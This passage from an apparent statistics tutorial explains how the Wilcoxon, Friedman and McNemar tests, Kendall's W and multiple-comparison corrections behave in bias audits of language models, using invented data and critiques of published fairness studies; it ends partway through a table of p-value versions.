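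John Pratt introduced this rule in *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures* (1959) because dropping zeros can lead to a paradox. The example has thirteen gaps: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. After dropping the zero, the one-sided p-value for a positive difference is 0.0171. Lowering every gap by half a point should weaken the evidence for a positive difference, but the p-value falls to 0.0133. This happens because the former zero becomes a small negative gap with rank 1, which pushes all the positive gaps up one rank. Under Pratt's rule, the positive gaps already had those higher ranks, so the p-value correctly rises from 0.0120 to 0.0133.

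Pratt's rule avoids the paradox, but it is not better at detecting differences in every case. Conover (1973), in *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, compared the two rules in large samples and found that each had more power in some situations. Either rule is defensible in an audit if the auditor chooses it in advance. Splitting with the ordinary formula is harder to defend because it can miss a consistent preference when many sentences are unaffected.

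An auditor should report the counts alongside the p-value, because none of these p-values measures how rare the effect is. In this case, 90 gaps were zero, eight favoured A and two favoured B. Including the zeros reduces the average gap from 4.7 points to 0.47 and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate from 5.0 to 0, yet a paired t-test on all 100 gaps still gives p = 0.016.

### Software defaults

Most statistical packages drop zero differences by default. SciPy does, but it also offers Pratt's rule and splitting. According to SAS's *Modifications of the Wilcoxon signed rank test and exact p-values* (2023), the standard SAS procedure has no option for Pratt's rule, although a published macro adds it. According to PSI AIMS's *Wilcoxon signed-rank test in SAS & StatXact®*, StatXact also excludes zeros by default but can include them in the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. JMP is an exception, and its *Wilcoxon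 Signed Rank Test* (2021) describes an adjustment based on Pratt's method.

R's `wilcox.test` function used to delete zeros before ranking, as Scholz noted in *feature and bug in wilcox.test* when asking the developers to add Pratt's rule. In March 2026, the R Project (2026) announced that the function could compute exact p-values when some gaps are tied. In an automated log, *check results fuzzyRankTests*, the positive rank sum for one dataset with zeros changed from 66.5 to 102 between the old and new output, and the p-value from 0.034 to 0.037. Switching from approximate to exact p-values would not change the rank sum, so the new version apparently no longer just deletes zeros before ranking. Because results can differ between versions, it helps to check the version of R before rerunning an old audit.

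The method of computing the p-value can matter as much as the rule for handling zeros. SciPy uses the normal approximation by default when there are more than 13 gaps and some are zero or tied. For the 100 invented gaps, this gives 0.017 after dropping the zeros, close to the exact 0.014. Under Pratt's rule it gives 0.052, which is twice the exact value for that rule and above the usual 0.05 threshold. The approximation is poor here because only ten of the 100 gaps can change sign. SciPy can run a permutation test instead, which avoids the problem.

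Rounding errors can also turn zeros into tiny gaps. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two subtractions that should both give 0.05 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place, and the test will rank them as different. In a four-pair example in the SciPy documentation, the p-value is 0.5625 with the raw scores and 0.5 after rounding the gaps. The effect could be much larger in an audit with many zeros. If rounding errors gave the 90 unchanged templates random signs, those gaps would take ranks 1 to 90, and the p-value would exceed 0.05 in about 87% of cases. The simplest fix is to round the gaps to a sensible number of decimals before running the test. In May 2026 the R Project changed its function's defaults to handle nearly equal gaps and added an option for gaps that are almost zero.

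### The smallest reachable p-value

An exact two-sided Wilcoxon test on five pairs, as in the police-dispatch audit, cannot reach significance at 0.05 because the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six pairs can reach significance, with a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.031, but only if all six differences have the same sign.

The minimum p-value depends on the number of nonzero gaps. If only five of an audit's 200 templates have nonzero gaps, the minimum is still 0.0625, whether the auditor drops the zeros or uses Pratt's rule.

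Other methods give smaller p-values for the same data. For five gaps in one direction, the normal approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.043, which the exact test cannot produce. A paired t-test on gaps of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points gives about 0.001, but that result depends on the gaps being normally distributed, and five gaps are too few to check this.

### Choosing by a normality check: the Bengali audit

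Many auditors choose between the t-test and the Wilcoxon test by checking whether their data are normally distributed. Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, audited 13 sentiment analysis tools for Bengali. Their dataset included 25,396 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, 11,724 that differed in religion (Hindu or Muslim) and 13,528 that differed in nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian). They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and ran a Shapiro-Wilk test, which rejected normality for every tool in all three categories. They therefore used the Wilcoxon test throughout, with a significance threshold of 0.0025.

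Most tools had a consistent preference, but not the same one:

| Comparison | Tools favouring each side | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 female, 4 male | 4 |
| Religion | 5 Muslim, 4 Hindu | 4 |
| Nationality | 10 Bangladeshi, 2 Indian | 1 |

The normality check was a poor way to choose the test. Das and colleagues applied it to the scores, but the paired t-test only needs the average gap between paired scores to be roughly normal. Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 will fail the check whatever the gaps look like, and with more than 10,000 pairs the average gap is usually close to normal.

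Testing the gaps for normality instead would not solve the problem. With thousands of items, a normality test detects departures too small to affect the t-test. With a dozen items, it misses serious ones, so auditors who rely on it would use the t-test where it is least reliable. The 5% limit on false alarms also applies to each test on its own, and may not hold when the same data are used to choose the test.

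The t-test and the Wilcoxon test also test different hypotheses. Das and colleagues stated their null hypotheses in terms of mean scores, which the Wilcoxon test does not compare. One of their tools scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at 0.00003 with the word Hindus use for elder sister and at 0.99 with the word Muslims use. If a tool made a few jumps of that size in favour of Muslims but slightly favoured Hindus in all other sentences, the mean would favour Muslims, but the Wilcoxon test could favour Hindus. With this many pairs, the t-test was the natural choice for a hypothesis about means. The Wilcoxon test would have suited a hypothesis about how consistently a tool favours one side.

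Das and colleagues also repeated each test on ten separate tenths of the data and checked whether at least eight of the ten results were significant. Three tools had a significant gender gap in the full dataset but in only one to three of the tenths, so Das and colleagues counted them among the tools without a fixed preference. This standard is strict because a test on a tenth of the data has much less power, and those tools may well have small but real gaps.

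### Hedging and tone in career advice

A much smaller audit shows how zeros and skewed gaps affect published results. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B for career advice with 30 prompts. Each prompt came in eight versions, in which the user was younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused any request. The researchers then measured sentiment, politeness, negative tone and hedging (words such as "might" and "perhaps"), and used the Wilcoxon test to compare every pair of identities. With 28 pairs, four measures and two models, they made 224 comparisons. They did not correct the p-values for the number of comparisons, and they describe the results as hypotheses for further study.

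The strongest hedging result was that GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012). Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define hedging as a rate per 100 words, but all 16 averages they report are multiples of 1/30, as they would be if hedging words were counted in each answer and averaged over 30 answers. In that case, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in its 30 answers to the younger men and 12 in its 30 answers to the older women.

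The reported average gap and effect size then imply that the squared gaps add up to 16, so at most 16 prompts can have had a nonzero gap. In at least 14 prompts, the number of hedging words did not change. One pattern that fits all the published figures is 13 prompts with one more hedging word for the younger man, three with one fewer and 14 with no change. For that pattern, dropping the zeros and using the normal approximation without a continuity correction gives the published p-value of 0.012, while the exact p-value is 0.021.

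The result would still be significant on its own at 0.05, but the p-value describes only the prompts where the count changed, which are either a minority or a slight majority. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues checked that the gaps were roughly symmetric, partly by comparing the mean gap with the median gap. With at least 14 zeros and these totals, the median gap must be zero, while the mean is a third of a word. The typical prompt therefore got the same amount of hedging for both users.

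In LLaMA's sentiment scores, the larger of two average gaps had the larger Wilcoxon p-value. On a scale from −1 to 1, advice to older immigrant women was on average 0.20 less positive than advice to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047) and 0.24 less positive than advice to younger US-born men (p = 0.070). The 95% confidence interval for the second gap, −0.44 to −0.05, excludes zero. This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.070, because the interval concerns the mean and the Wilcoxon test uses ranks. A few answers with much lower sentiment would change the mean a lot but the ranks only a little. A paired t-test reconstructed from the published effect size gives a p-value of about 0.018 for the second comparison.

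## Comparing three or more groups or languages: the Friedman test and its follow-up comparisons

The economist Milton Friedman published the Friedman test in 1937. It checks whether some conditions tend to rank higher than others within the blocks, but it doesn't show which pairs of conditions differ.

### The calculation

In each of the ten invented templates, the group with the lowest score gets rank 1 and the group with the highest gets rank 3:

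| Template | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Rank sum** | **28** | **19** | **13** |

If the group made no difference, each rank sum would be close to 20, a third of the total. Friedman's statistic measures how far the rank sums R depart from that value. For n blocks and k conditions it is

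Q = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × Σ(R − n(k + 1)/2)²

The three departures are 8, −1 and −7, and their squares add up to 114. Multiplying by 12/120 gives a Q of 11.4. In large samples, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if the null hypothesis is true. With 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.003.

Because the ranking happens inside each row, neither the differences between templates nor the sizes of the gaps affect Q.

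### The null hypothesis and the assumptions

The null hypothesis is that, within a block, every ordering of the conditions is equally likely. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, call this exchangeability, meaning that relabelling the conditions would not change the joint distribution of the scores. Three groups can be ordered in six ways, so ten templates give 6¹⁰ (about 60.5 million) equally likely tables of ranks. Q is at least 11.4 in 119,898 of them, so the exact p-value is 0.002.

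The Friedman test requires independent blocks, although scores within a block can be correlated. The scores within each block must also be meaningful to rank, but different templates can use different scales, which the Wilcoxon test would not allow.

Tied scores share ranks, as tied gaps do in the Wilcoxon test, and the formula needs a correction for them. Suppose the auditor adds 90 templates in which all three groups get the same score. Each adds a rank of 2 to every column, so the rank sums still differ from their expected value by 8, −1 and −7. The uncorrected formula divides by ten times as many templates, which lowers Q to 1.14 and raises p to 0.57. The correction removes the fully tied templates from the denominator and restores Q to 11.4. As with zero gaps in the Wilcoxon test, the p-value then reflects only the templates in which the groups' scores differed.

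The Friedman test needs a score in every cell. If some scores are missing by accident, the auditor can use the Skillings-Mack test instead. The Durbin test is for audits that leave cells empty by design. Each block must cover the same number of conditions, each condition must appear equally often, and each pair of conditions must appear together equally often. Suppose an audit covers seven languages but can afford to translate each prompt into only three. Seven prompts are enough for every pair of languages to appear together exactly once, and the auditor can repeat the pattern with further sets of seven. With complete blocks, the Durbin test is the same as the Friedman test.

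The Friedman test cannot detect some differences between groups. In *Detection coherence of tests*, Grendár (2026) gives an example of three conditions whose scores have the same centre but spreads in the ratio 1:2:3. Each condition is equally likely to score above or below any other, so all three have an expected mean rank of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, a test at the 5% level rejects in only about 5.2% of large audits, and adding more templates doesn't help. A model could therefore pass even if it scored some sentences about group C far too high and others far too low.

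Grendár concludes that auditors and other researchers should abandon tests with such blind spots. That goes too far if the question is whether a model consistently favours one group, because no group in the example has a consistent advantage. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike, so an auditor should also compare the spread of the scores.

### More accurate p-values

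The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and a rather poor one in small audits. Ronald Iman and James Davenport proposed an alternative in 1980 that converts Q into an F statistic:

F = (n − 1)Q/(n(k − 1) − Q)

For the invented table, F is 9 × 11.4/(20 − 11.4), or 11.9. With 2 and 18 degrees of freedom, p is 0.0005. Jan and Shieh (2025), in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures*, propose another F statistic with different degrees of freedom. The four available p-values are:

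| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared approximation | 0.0033 |
| Iman-Davenport | 0.0005 |
| Jan-Shieh | 0.0016 |
| Exact calculation | 0.0020 |

For this table, the Iman-Davenport p-value is a quarter of the exact one, a larger relative error than that of the chi-squared version, even though the usual advice is to prefer Iman-Davenport because the chi-squared version is too conservative. Jan and Shieh compared the approximations with exact critical values in designs with three to eight blocks. With four or five conditions, the chi-squared p-values were generally too large, and the F-based ones were somewhat too small but closer to the exact values. They found no clear pattern with three conditions.

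The choice of approximation can change whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In an agricultural experiment that Jan and Shieh reanalysed, with five levels of potash and only three blocks, the p-value was 0.066 with the chi-squared approximation, 0.020 with Iman-Davenport and 0.036 with their own method. An auditor with few templates should use an exact or permutation p-value, which is quick to compute at that size.

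### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how consistently the groups rank across templates. It equals Q divided by Q's maximum, n(k − 1), which here gives 11.4/20 = 0.57. W would be 1 if the groups ranked in the same order on every template and 0 if their rank sums were equal.

W is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between pairs of templates' rankings, which is (nW − 1)/(n − 1), or 0.52 in this case. When the group has no effect, the expected average correlation is zero, so the expected value of W is 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten templates and 0.001 for a thousand. A W of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable with ten templates but highly significant with a thousand.

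W does not measure the size of the gaps. If all the gaps in the table shrank to a thousandth of their size, W would still be 0.57. W also depends on what the auditor uses as a block. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore, adding languages, hobbies and other details that suggested one of eight groups (four ethnicities by two genders). If the jobs are the blocks, W for one model shows how consistently that model orders the groups from job to job. An auditor could instead average each group's results over the jobs and use the models as blocks, and W would then show how far the 18 models agree on the order. W can be much higher in the second case simply because averaging over 100 jobs removes most of the noise, so values of W from audits with different blocks are not comparable.

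### Two conditions

With two conditions, the Friedman test reduces to the sign test, because ranking two scores only records which is higher. For groups A and B alone, the rank sums are 18 and 12, and Q is 3.6. The chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.058, and the exact calculation gives 0.109, the same as the sign test. The Wilcoxon test gives a much smaller p-value of 0.014.

An auditor who drops from three groups to two should therefore switch to the Wilcoxon test. In large samples with normally distributed gaps, the Friedman test on two groups needs about 50% more items than the Wilcoxon test to detect the same difference.

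The Friedman test loses less power, relative to its parametric counterpart, as the number of conditions grows. That counterpart is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which extends the paired t-test to three or more conditions. When the data are ideal for ANOVA, the Friedman test needs about 57% more blocks than ANOVA for the same power with two conditions, 40% more with three and 15% more with ten. In practice the two tests often agree. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), cites Friedman's own comparison on 56 problems, where ANOVA alone found a difference at the 5% level in two and the Friedman test alone in four.

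### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction

The Friedman result for the invented table does not show which groups differ. Testing all three pairs at the 5% level could produce at least one false alarm (Type I error) in up to 15% of audits. The probability of at least one such error in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive among the three pairwise comparisons at or below 5%. The auditor runs a Wilcoxon test on each pair and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the last below 0.05. At the first failure, the auditor stops and treats that pair and any remaining pairs as not significant. Equivalently, the auditor can multiply the sorted p-values by 3, 2 and 1, raise any result that is lower than the one before it to match, and then compare each with 0.05.

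| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Threshold | Corrected p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.0020 | 0.0167 | 0.006 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.0137 | 0.025 | 0.027 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.29 | No |

The p-value for B and C is exact. Several of their gaps are tied, and software that uses the normal approximation gives 0.26 instead.

The correction gets stricter with more groups because there are more pairs to compare. Eight groups, for example, form 28 pairs. An auditor who cares only about differences from one reference group can plan fewer comparisons. In *MIRAGE*, comparing each of the four religious versions of a prompt with the secular one takes four tests instead of ten. The auditor has to choose the reference group before seeing the results.

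Holm's correction controls the family-wise error rate without a preliminary Friedman test. The Friedman test is still useful for checking whether the group matters at all, and it can find a difference when no single pair reaches significance. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The overall test was significant, but the best and worst versions differed by 1.18 in mean rank, less than the 1.25 that the follow-up test required. Such a result supports only the conclusion that some of the versions differ.

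García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, describe corrections that gain power by using the logical links between pairs. If a model treats A and C differently, it can't treat B the same as both. So once the test of A and C is significant, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true, and Shaffer's correction compares both remaining p-values with 0.05. The corrected p-value for A and B would then be 0.014 instead of 0.027. This works if the null hypothesis is that the model's output doesn't depend on which of the two groups a text mentions, but not if it is that the median gap is zero, because the median gap can be zero between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C.

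In an example with five classifiers and 30 data sets, García and Herrera found that five of the ten pairs differed significantly with Holm's correction and six with Shaffer's. They found eight with a more laborious method that examines every set of null hypotheses that could be true together. Holm's correction is a good default because it is simple and makes no assumption about how the hypotheses are related.

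### Nemenyi's test and the objection to mean ranks

Many papers follow the Friedman test with Nemenyi's test, which compares the mean ranks that the Friedman test has already produced. Two conditions differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

CD = q√(k(k + 1)/(6n))

The constant q adjusts for the number of pairs compared and is 2.343 for three conditions at the 5% level. With ten templates, the critical difference is 1.05. The mean ranks are 2.8 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.3 for C. Only A and C differ by more than the critical difference, so only that pair differs significantly.

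The Wilcoxon tests also separated A from B because they use the sizes of the gaps, which Nemenyi's test ignores. The exact method of Eisinga and colleagues, which gives a more accurate p-value, does not separate them either. Its p-value for A and B is 0.056 before any correction for the number of pairs, compared with 0.014 from the Wilcoxon test.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, make a more fundamental objection. Whether A and B differ significantly can depend on which other conditions are in the audit, even though the scores for A and B stay the same. In their example, five algorithms have these accuracies on 20 data sets:

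| Algorithm | First ten data sets | Last ten data sets | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 4.5 |

A and B each win ten times by 30 points, so a sign test, Wilcoxon test or t-test on the two of them gives a p-value of 1. But in the first ten data sets, C, D and E all fall between A and B, so B leads by four ranks. In the last ten, none of them falls in between, so A leads by only one. The mean ranks therefore differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, and B counts as better than A under the test.

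Other conditions in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 data sets on which B usually scored higher than A, while C, D and E scored far above both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B in 94% of simulations and the mean-rank test in 4.6%. C, D and E never came between A and B, so they did not affect the difference in mean ranks. But the formula for the critical difference assumes that all five algorithms could take any rank, which makes the threshold √5 times as high as it would be for A and B alone.

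The problem also occurs in real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets. For one pair, the mean-rank test's result depended on which two other classifiers were included. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices and not for the other three. The Wilcoxon p-value for that pair was 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers were included.

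In a bias audit, adding a Hindu version of each prompt could therefore change whether the auditor reports a gap between the Muslim and Christian versions. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two conditions with a test that uses only those two, with a correction for the number of pairs. They suggest the Wilcoxon test if the gaps are roughly symmetric and the sign test otherwise. Mean ranks always give a consistent order, whereas pairwise tests can occasionally put A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Mean ranks are a reasonable summary of where each group stands among the groups in the audit, but a claim that a model favours one group over another needs a test of those two.

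### What to compare across languages

The same tests can compare languages, with each prompt as a block and its translations as the conditions. But a difference in raw scores between languages may be unrelated to bias against a group. A translator may have chosen a milder word for "irritating". The model may also be calibrated differently across languages, such as by giving less extreme scores in those that were rare in its training data.

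Suppose a model scores the Spanish version of each of ten invented templates 6 points below the English version, for both group A and group B. A Wilcoxon test comparing the languages gives p = 0.002 for each group, because all ten differences have the same sign. But the gap between A and B is the same in both languages for every template. The raw scores show that Spanish texts score lower, but not that the model is more biased in Spanish.

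To compare bias across languages, the auditor should first compute the gap between the groups within each language. With two languages, a Wilcoxon test compares the English gap with the Spanish gap for each template. With three or more, the Friedman test compares the columns of gaps. The null hypothesis is that the bias is the same in every language. A model that favours group A by 5 points in every language satisfies this hypothesis, so the auditor also needs to test the gap within each language.

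Taking gaps removes a constant shift between languages, but not a difference in scale. If Spanish scores cover half the range of English ones, the Spanish gaps will be about half as large even if the model orders the sentences identically. Signed gaps show whether the bias moves towards one group, while absolute gaps show how much the group matters in either direction. Random variation in the answers makes absolute gaps larger, so a language can appear more biased just because the model's answers vary more in it.

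For every model and scenario in their police-dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues computed the gap in priority between the two versions of the call, separately in English and in Mandarin, and then correlated the two sets of gaps. They interpret a high correlation as a sign that both the direction and the size of the bias carry over, but the correlation would still be perfect if every Mandarin gap were twice the English one, or a full level higher. A paired test on the gaps would detect either difference.

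Raw scores are the right input when the concern is the outcome for speakers of a language. If a company's model gives equally favourable reviews lower scores in Spanish, Spanish-speaking businesses are disadvantaged whatever the cause. Comparing raw scores depends heavily on the quality of the translations.

### Six languages in INCLUDE

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) introduced INCLUDE, a benchmark of stereotypes about Indian groups in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). Six open models received sentences with a blank, such as one about a Sikh man's nature, along with a stereotyped word ("quarrelsome") and an opposite one ("compromising"). The bias score is the model's loss on the opposite word minus its loss on the stereotyped word. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the word's tokens, the pieces a model splits text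 into. A positive score means the model gave the stereotyped word's tokens a higher probability on average.

The Friedman test found a significant difference between languages, with W = 0.074 and p below 0.001. With 13,716 scores, even a very weak pattern can be significant. A W of 0.074 means that the order of the languages was barely consistent from one block to another.

Bhatnagar then ran Wilcoxon tests on all 15 pairs of languages with Holm's correction. English differed significantly from each of the others:

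| Language | Mean bias score | Corrected p-value against English |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.46 | 0.002 |
| Hindi | 1.41 | below 0.001 |
| English | 1.40 | |
| Marathi | 1.39 | below 0.001 |
| Tamil | 1.38 | 0.001 |
| Hinglish | 1.30 | 0.001 |

English has only the fourth-lowest mean bias, after Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish. Bhatnagar nevertheless concludes that the models show less bias in English than in any of the Indian languages, and attributes this to safety training that focuses on English.

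One likely reason is that the means and the tests use different scores. Before averaging, Bhatnagar replaced every negative score with zero, so that preferences for the opposite word would not cancel out stereotypes. The published sample of raw scores includes values such as −2.875, which suggests that the tests used scores without this change. This replacement can change which of two languages has the higher mean. Suppose a model scores 5 on three English prompts and −1 on the other seven, and 1.2 on each of ten Hindi prompts. English has the lower mean on the raw scores (0.8 against 1.2) but the higher mean after the replacement (1.5 against 1.2).

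Ranks and means can also disagree without any such change if English scores lower on most prompts but much higher on a few. The pairs of Indian languages show a similar mismatch. Bengali differed significantly from Hindi, whose mean is 0.05 lower, but not from Hinglish, whose mean is 0.16 lower.

The p-values don't show which language has less bias, because a two-sided test gives the same p-value in either direction. The rank sums, or the number of prompts on which English scored lower, would show this. Without them, the results show only that English differs from the other languages, and the direction depends on how one summarises the scores.

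The cause is even less certain. Each bias score is a difference within one language, which removes some of the language's general effect on the model's loss. But the scale of the scores may still differ between languages, partly because models split words in Indian scripts into more tokens. Translation may also contribute. GPT-4o translated the prompts, and bilingual reviewers corrected them and rated how well each preserved the stereotype. Agreement between reviewers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.98 for Hinglish but 0.36 for Bengali, the language with the highest mean. One of the six models, GPT-2, never had safety training.

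The benchmark also includes four embedding models, which convert text into vectors. Bhatnagar measured how much closer a group's vector was to that of a stereotyped word than to that of an opposite word. English showed the most bias in these models, and W was 0.334 (p = 0.005). Bhatnagar takes the higher W as evidence that language matters more in these models than in the other six.

The two values of W are probably not comparable. Since Q is n(k − 1)W, a W of 0.334 with that p-value implies about ten blocks, although there were 1,296 scores. The corrected p-value of 0.029 for English against Bengali also implies ten, because it equals 15 × 2/1,024, the smallest corrected value that ten pairs can produce. Bhatnagar therefore seems to have averaged many scores into each block, which reduces noise and raises W. The open models' W must come from more than 50 blocks, since a W of that size from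 fewer blocks could not have given a p-value below 0.001.

### Consistency of ordering in RupeeBias

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) report W alongside a measure of gap size in *RupeeBias*. They asked nine models for economic advice on behalf of Indian technology workers, such as what salary to expect or what to charge for a website. Each prompt mentioned one of 87 identifiers on six axes: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

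For each combination of worker profile and question wording, Nair and colleagues ranked the identifiers on an axis by the figure the model gave. These combinations are the blocks, and W shows whether the same identifiers kept getting the higher figures. The size measure is the average percentage difference between two prompts that differ only in the identifier. Five of the models show how far the two measures can diverge:

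| Model | Average difference | W in English | W in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 0.273 | 0.199 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 0.274 | 0.344 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 0.115 | 0.124 |

DeepSeek and Sarvam had the largest differences but the least consistent orderings. Much of their apparent bias may be instability, since the size measure ignores direction and so counts random variation as a difference. In another check that supports this, Nair and colleagues correlated the orderings that a model produced under different wordings of the same question and took the lowest correlation in each setting. In English, these lowest correlations averaged 0.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.03 for DeepSeek and −0.08 for Sarvam. An arbitrary answer can still lose a person money, but a group loses out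 systematically only if the differences consistently go against it. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller differences that more often favoured the same identifiers, especially for urban or rural location, where W reached 0.54 in Hinglish.

Nair and colleagues tested each axis by running a Friedman test for each type of advice and combining the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the null hypotheses are true and the m tests are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. They then applied a correction for the number of combined tests.

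Independence is doubtful here because the types of advice share the same model and identifier phrases, and the questions about pay rises and counter-offers also share employers and experience levels. Dependence can have a large effect. Four independent p-values of 0.10 combine to 0.018, but if the four tests are copies of one another, the combined p-value should still be 0.10. The individual p-values may also be too small before they are combined, because different wordings of a question about the same profile count as separate blocks.

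A significant combined result doesn't mean that the orderings agree across types of advice either. A model could consistently suggest higher salaries to one religious group and higher freelance prices to another, and Fisher's method would count both as evidence of an effect of religion.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hinglish, Nair and colleagues report a W of 0.111 for caste and mark it as not significant. With 24 caste identifiers and 18 blocks, the fewest for any type of advice, that W would give Q = 46 on 23 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.003. The tests may have used fewer blocks than the design provides. Invalid answers could explain this, because a Friedman test drops the whole block if one of its 24 figures is missing.

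Nair and colleagues compared English and Hinglish using differences within each language, so that a general shift in the figures wouldn't be mistaken for bias. The average difference fell from 14.3% in English to 9.3% in Hinglish for Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose from 26.7% to 38.7% for DeepSeek. They also correlated the rankings of the identifiers in the two languages. The rankings were relatively stable for urban or rural location but less so for religion, so an audit in English alone could misidentify which religious groups a model favours in Hinglish.

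## Comparing two sets of yes/no decisions: McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares the number of items whose outcome changes in one direction with the number that change in the other. It is the chi-squared equivalent of a formula for comparing percentages from matched data, one of two that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947).

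Suppose a model accepts or rejects 400 invented applications, each judged once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B:

| | Accepted as B | Rejected as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted as A** | 250 | 30 | 280 |
| **Rejected as A** | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| **Total** | 264 | 136 | 400 |

The acceptance rate is 70% with A names and 66% with B names.

### The 44 discordant pairs

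In 356 of the pairs, the decision was the same for both names. These pairs add 250 acceptances and 106 rejections to each group's total, so they cannot create a gap. The difference of 16 acceptances comes from the 44 discordant pairs, of which 30 favour A and 14 favour B.

If the name has no effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either group, and the expected split is 22 to 22. Writing b and c for the two counts, McNemar's statistic is

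χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 16²/44 = 5.82

With one degree of freedom, p is 0.016.

The two acceptance rates alone are not enough to compute the p-value. Rates of 70% and 66% could also come from 16 changes in favour of A and none in favour of B, which would give a p-value below 0.0001, or from 100 in favour of A and 84 in favour of B, which would give 0.24. The documentation for the *mcnemar* function in the Python library mlxtend has a similar example for classifiers, in which two tables with the same accuracies, 99.6% and 99.7%, give p-values of 0.006 and 0.155.

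An ordinary two-proportion test treats the data as 800 separate applications and gives a p-value of 0.225. Because it ignores the matching, its standard error for the difference is 3.3 percentage points, about twice the correct value of 1.6.

### Difference and odds ratio

The acceptance rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2 points. This is a Wald interval, based on the standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the total number of pairs. A textbook chapter, *categorical data and contingency tables*, recommends the Wald interval for large samples and Newcombe's method for small ones.

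The other common effect size is the odds ratio, b/c, which is 30/14 or 2.1, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.0. Suppose an A name multiplies an application's odds of acceptance by ψ. Acceptance as A and rejection as B is then ψ times as likely as the reverse, however strong the application is. *Analysis of Matched Data*, a text from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), explains that the number of discordant pairs in one direction follows a binomial distribution whose probability depends only on the odds ratio. That probability is ψ/(1 + ψ), and the observed share of 30/44 corresponds to a ψ of 2.1. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, it has no such odds, and the ratio only compares two counts.

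With an odds ratio of 2.1, the model accepts A names only 6% more often (280 times against 264), not twice as often. The ratio also does not reflect how rare the changes are. If the auditor added 3,600 applications whose decisions did not depend on the name, the odds ratio and the p-value would stay the same, but the difference in acceptance rates would fall from 4 percentage points to 0.4. A report should therefore give all four counts.

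The odds ratio can be undefined when all the changes go one way. In the study of AI-written explanations by Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health to 12 of 43 students in poor health. When the researchers relabelled the same students' health as very good, the model mentioned it to none of them. All 12 discordant pairs therefore go in the same direction, and the odds ratio, 12/0, is undefined. Van den Bulck and colleagues add 0.5 to both counts in such cases, which gives an odds ratio of 25. Adding 0.1 instead would give 121, so the size of the ratio is largely arbitrary. The two percentages, 28% and 0%, describe the result better.

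### Four versions of the p-value

Software offers several ways to turn b and c into a p-value. The table applies them to the invented applications and to a medical example with fewer discordant pairs:

| Version | Calculation | 30 and 14 changes | 16 and 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (b − c)²/(b + c) | 0.016 | 0.033 |
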